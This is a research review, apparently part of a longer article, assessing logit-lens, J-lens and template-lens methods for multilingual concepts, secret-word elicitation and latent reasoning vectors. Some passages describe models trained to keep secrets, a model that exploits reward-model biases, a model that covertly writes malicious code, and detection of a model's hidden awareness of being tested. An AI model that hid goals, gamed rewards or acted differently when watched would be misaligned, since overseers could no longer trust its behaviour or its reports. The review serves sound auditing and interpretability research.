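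Length alone can't explain why Chinese wins in the end, because the lens uses the same word vectors at every layer. But it can if the model adds the language late. Take an invented model in which the first axis represents the concept of a flower and the second represents the language. The Chinese vector is (0.8, -0.6), and the English vector is (0.8, 0.6) made 15% longer, or (0.92, 0.69):

| Stage | Activation | Score of "flower" | Score of "花" |
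|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, concept only | (25, 0) | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Late layer, Chinese added | (25, -10) | 16.1 | 26.0 |

The lens shows English first and Chinese later, although the activation never contained anything English. In the middle layer, the activation's cosine with both words is exactly 0.8. Repeating the analysis with cosine similarity, after folding in the gain and centring, would therefore largely answer Nanda. Another check is to measure each word's average score and spread over unrelated prompts, then express its score as standard deviations above that average. This removes the advantage of a longer vector, because its spread is proportionally larger.

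Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, made the stronger claim that models choose their important words in English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared during processing. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the model trained on the most languages. The researchers also reported how much of each share came from words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, because the lens can't show which language those belong to.

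Nouns and verbs appeared in English much more often than function words did. In one Dutch sentence, Llama's activations showed English words for the content words, but not "and" for "en". This counts somewhat against Nanda's explanation, since a general length advantage should help "and" too. However, the percentages still depend on dot products with output embeddings. They would be more informative alongside a control, such as the share of Dutch words whose German equivalents appear.

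The steering experiments in the same study don't have this problem, because the vectors came from differences between activations. For each of 72 words, the researchers built a separate steering vector from sentences in each language, then used these vectors to try to make the model use the word in a sentence. English vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from all languages should work about equally well if the model's concepts are language-neutral.

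That doesn't quite follow. A model that knows English best may represent an English sentence more clearly, which would give a cleaner vector for the same language-neutral concept. The vectors from different languages were also fairly similar. When the researchers mixed activations for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch, this mainly changed the language of the answer and had little effect on accuracy. That is consistent with the model representing the fact in a shared form and the language separately, though Llama tended to answer in English when given a mixture of English and German.

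A model can share concepts between languages without using English as an intermediary. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined models trained on different mixtures of languages, using a tool that breaks their computation into learned features. Shared structures appeared even without English or any dominant language, so they don't depend on English dominance. Late layers used a small set of language features to choose the output language. A model trained mostly on English may still align shared concepts with English.

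*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first word of the written reasoning in three newer models. On English science questions, Qwen-3 shifted to English words earlier than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, which had similar curves until the final layers, where Swallow moved to English and CAT-Thinking to other languages. But the lens may only be picking up the model's prediction of the next word, because a model about to begin its reasoning in English should show English words. The test also counts all English words together instead of looking for the translation of a particular word. The paper treats the lens results as suggestive, not causal.

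*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the most direct intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "小" (small) and answered "大" (big). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped these English words for "long" and "longer", the answer became "长", the Chinese for "long". The lens also showed the word "Chinese", so the model may represent the language of the answer separately.

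The logit lens gave much the same sequence on this prompt, so the English words aren't a product of the Jacobian. But both lenses use the same output embeddings and could share the bias that Nanda describes. The objection about France and Paris also applies to the swap, because replacing "big" may partly replace "大".

As with the countries and capitals, it would help to compare the layers at which the English and Chinese swaps start to work. Another test could swap only the part of each English vector that is perpendicular to the vector for its Chinese translation. If the answer still changed, that would show that the specifically English part affects it.

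A learned feature from the same paper illustrates why "English" may be the wrong label. It was active on phrases such as "in the range of 0, 1", and its top J-lens words were "limits", "Limit" and "lím", forms of one word in more than one language. A direction like this represents an idea that several languages can express, and which word ranks first may depend on the lengths of the vectors.

There is good evidence that multilingual models share concepts between languages and that these concepts affect their answers. In models trained mostly on English, the lens often shows the English word first. Nanda thinks the results on balance favour English as the default, but expects Chinese models to use a mixture. The claim that the models work in English needs evidence that the specifically English part of the representation has an effect, and none of these experiments isolates that part.

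### Can a lens reveal a secret word?

Usually nobody knows for certain what an activation represents, which makes it hard to measure how often a lens is right. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by training models to keep a secret that the researchers chose. In one version, the model gives hints about a word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The researchers can apply the logit lens, pass the results to an auditor model, and check whether the auditor guesses the secret.

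The lens helped the auditor, but methods that need only the model's text did better in most settings. The most successful of these was to write the start of a reply in which the model reveals the secret, then let the model continue. The results support the claim that activations can reveal a secret, but not the claim that a lens is the best way to find one.

Researchers who know the secret can count hits, but those hits may still have a simple explanation. If the hint is "It circles the Earth and causes the tides", "moon" may rank high in any model that reads it, even one without a secret. Giving the same hints to the original model, before it learned the secret, would show how much of the score comes from the text.

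Testing several models with different secrets makes it easier to rule out chance. Suppose we have 20 such models and, for each one, rank all 20 secrets by their lens scores. If the scores had nothing to do with the training, a model's own secret would rank first 5% of the time, or in one model on average. The probability of ten or more such hits would be about one in a hundred million. Because every secret is also a control word for the other 19 models, a word that scores high in every model can produce at most one hit.

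Gurnee and colleagues ran a related test without training a secret into the model. They asked it to think of an item from some category without revealing it yet, then looked for its eventual answer in the J-lens while the model was still processing the request. On seven such prompts, the answer ranked at or near the top in the finished assistant model but usually not in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, so the request alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But seven prompts is a small sample, and the model's favourite answer in a category might rank high whenever the category comes up, so other popular answers would make good controls.

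They also applied the J-lens to two models trained to behave badly. One had learned to exploit the biases of the systems that score models during training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words appeared at the start of replies that looked unremarkable. This is closer to what an auditor would need, but the researchers already knew what to look for. With 25 words per position and many layers, it's easy to notice the words that fit and ignore the rest. The researchers could measure a hit rate by fixing a word list in advance, or by having someone who doesn't know the training choose between several possible secrets.

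In a more systematic test, an automated investigator used J-lens results from six conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 18 claims about what the model was thinking. Another model scored its answers and evidence from 0 to 10. A second version of the investigator instead used natural-language autoencoders, trained models that describe activations in sentences. The two versions did about equally well on four conversations, but the J-lens version scored much lower on the other two (4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9).

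However, the correct answers in this test came from earlier work with the same autoencoders. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the autoencoders, the model had taken the user to be Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no Russian-specific words there, so the investigator answered no and lost points, though that answer may have been right. Training a model with a known secret would have settled the matter, which is the main advantage of that approach.

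The J-lens results on test awareness have the same limitation. The researchers scored about 94,000 positions by how strongly the lens favoured "fictional" and "simulation" over 100 unrelated words. The autoencoder method had marked 198 of these positions as showing hidden awareness of a test. The J-lens score separated those 198 from the rest with an AUC of 0.853.

That is far better than guessing, but most of the alarms would still be false. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 10% of ordinary positions would catch about 58% of the marked ones. Only about 115 of the 9,500 alarms, or about 1.2%, would then be correct. A hit rate measured on models that all have a secret doesn't show how often an alarm would be right when secrets are rare.

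The J-lens also can't show a secret as a whole word if the tokenizer splits that word. In a test where a model considered blackmail, it could show only "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a *template lens* for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the model's activations at that point, and computed the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. This lens found "blackmail" directly.

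On 126 questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse as the concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes gave the final answer too early, and a few words came up in many texts where they didn't fit. It can also find a secret only if someone has already put the word on the list.

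A lens can expose a secret that corresponds to a word, and secrets trained into a model are among the few cases where we can measure how often this works. It is less clear whether a lens works better than reading the model's output. The J-lens detector for hints that a model follows without saying so also didn't clearly outperform word counts.

### Can people read continuous reasoning vectors as words?

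Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text. A *latent reasoning model* instead feeds the activation from its last layer back in as the next input, in place of a word's input embedding. After a fixed number of these vectors, it writes the answer as text. The two most studied methods are Coconut and CODI. Coconut replaces written reasoning with vectors one step at a time during training. CODI trains one model to reason both in text and in vectors, and to produce similar activations at the answer either way.

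These vectors come out of the last layer, so output embeddings are a more natural reference for them than for visual tokens. The logit lens shows which word the model would have written if it had returned to text at that point. But the vector may not work like that word when the model uses it as input. CODI, for example, passes each vector through a small extra network before feeding it back in.

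The papers that introduced the two methods included a few readings of this kind, which *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) summarizes. For CODI, on some maths problems that the model answered correctly, the five closest words included the results of intermediate steps. For Coconut, the probabilities of different words suggested that the model was exploring several lines of reasoning at once. These were mainly case studies and gave little indication of how often such readings would succeed.

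In a December 2025 post, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, tested a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. They first checked whether it benefits from its reasoning vectors at all. Earlier comparisons had used a separate model that never saw written reasoning in training, so any advantage could have come from the training. They therefore trained one model that could answer directly, reason in text or reason in vectors:

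| Test | Direct answer | Reasoning in vectors | Reasoning in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (maths) | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| MultiArith (maths) | 67.8% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| SVAMP (maths) | 45.8% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2% | 66.9% | 64.8% |

The vectors helped with maths but not with common-sense questions, so the researchers read them on maths problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 more people, and then each member recruits 2 people. The steps are $3+5=8$, $8\times2=16$ and $8+16=24$. The logit lens showed 8 at the third of six vectors and 16 at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems made from 20 templates, the intermediate results had high probabilities at these two positions, even when the model's final answer was wrong. Readings from the other vectors were mostly uninterpretable.

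Neither 8 nor 16 is in the problem, so the model can't have copied them. Next-word prediction is harder to rule out, because CODI learned from written reasoning in which these numbers come next. The vectors might show what the model would have written but have no effect on its answer.

To test this, Cywinski and colleagues replaced single vectors with averages from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate results. When the results were different, accuracy fell, but only for the third and fifth vectors. Replacing the fifth vector with an average from problems with a different second result made the model give the answer matching that result much more often than a random vector did. It still didn't do so very often, which makes sense because the problem still pointed to the original answer.

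They then removed the specific numbers from the model's activations for the problem by averaging over 50 versions of it with different numbers. After this, the model almost never got the right answer. Putting back the original reasoning vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate results did equally well, but vectors with different results didn't help. The model therefore seems to take mainly the intermediate numbers from these vectors, but it usually needs information from the problem too.

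*Scratchpad Thinking* independently found a similar pattern in a CODI model, where even-numbered steps stored numbers and odd-numbered steps carried out operations. This matches storage in the third and fifth vectors if the numbering starts from zero. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also reports that the vectors encode compressed reasoning steps, but that the early ones matter most. Cywinski and colleagues, however, could replace the first two with averages from other problems without hurting performance. The findings may be compatible, since an early vector could have an essential role that doesn't depend on the numbers in the problem.

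Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the readings on a larger scale, with Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. They looked for complete solutions in the ten closest words to each vector. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, one vector had 3 and 10 among its closest words, and the next had 30. A later vector had 5 and 8, and the next had 40 as its closest word. Two vectors after that, the closest words included 70, the correct total.

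A search program started from the answer and worked backwards, checking that the numbers for each step appeared before its result:

| Type of solution | Coconut, GPT-2 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution, all numbers found in the vectors | 65% | 8 to 17% |
| Correct solution, numbers from the problem also allowed | 93% | 65 to 71% |
| Best of five solutions to other problems | 2 to 8% across the models | 2 to 8% across the models |

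The first two rows cover problems that the models answered correctly. When the models answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution only 24 to 36% of the time, even when numbers from the problem were allowed.

The gap between real and random solutions is large, but the control is a little too easy. Allowing numbers from the problem helps the real solution most, because the numbers in a solution to some other problem usually don't occur in this one. A harder control would combine the problem's numbers incorrectly, such as $10\times8=80$ and $5\times3=15$. If 80 and 15 were among the closest words as often as 30 and 40, the vectors might only show plausible products rather than the calculation the model is doing.

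A second method in the same study addresses this difficulty. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each vector, finds a calculation that could have produced it, and then changes one of the numbers in the math problem. If the vector represents $10\times3$, changing 10 minutes to 11 should change its top number from 30 to 33. If it represents the wrong combination $5\times3$, the top number should stay the same. The method doesn't require knowing the correct solution in advance.

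The researchers made three such changes for each step in 460 problems. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, they could confirm a full solution in 93% of correct answers when they required one change per step to give the predicted number, 84% when they required two, and 67% when they required all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. They were also up to 49 points lower in the Coconut version of Llama than in GPT-2, so an architecture that is easy to interpret in one model can be much harder to interpret in another.

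These checks change the problem, not the vectors, so they show that the vectors track the calculation but not that the answer depends on them. For CODI, the replacements by Cywinski and colleagues show that the answer does depend on the vectors. There is some evidence of this for Coconut too, because its answers to maths problems often changed when it was forced to stop early and had fewer vectors to work with.

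On logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI models almost always gave the same answer without any reasoning vectors. After equal training, Coconut did no better with its vectors than without them, and CODI was within 0.4 percentage points. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* also reports that Coconut reached 96.6% accuracy without its vectors, because it had learned to get the answer directly from the question. The claim that Coconut explores many paths at once came partly from reading its vectors on puzzles of this kind, but the model doesn't need those vectors to solve the puzzles, whatever words they resemble.

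The claim therefore holds for small models doing simple arithmetic. The words closest to the important vectors are often the intermediate results, and replacing those vectors can change the answer as predicted. Both research teams warn that training may have made the vectors unusually easy to interpret, because Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. Without such examples, training would do less to keep a model's reasoning vectors close to words.
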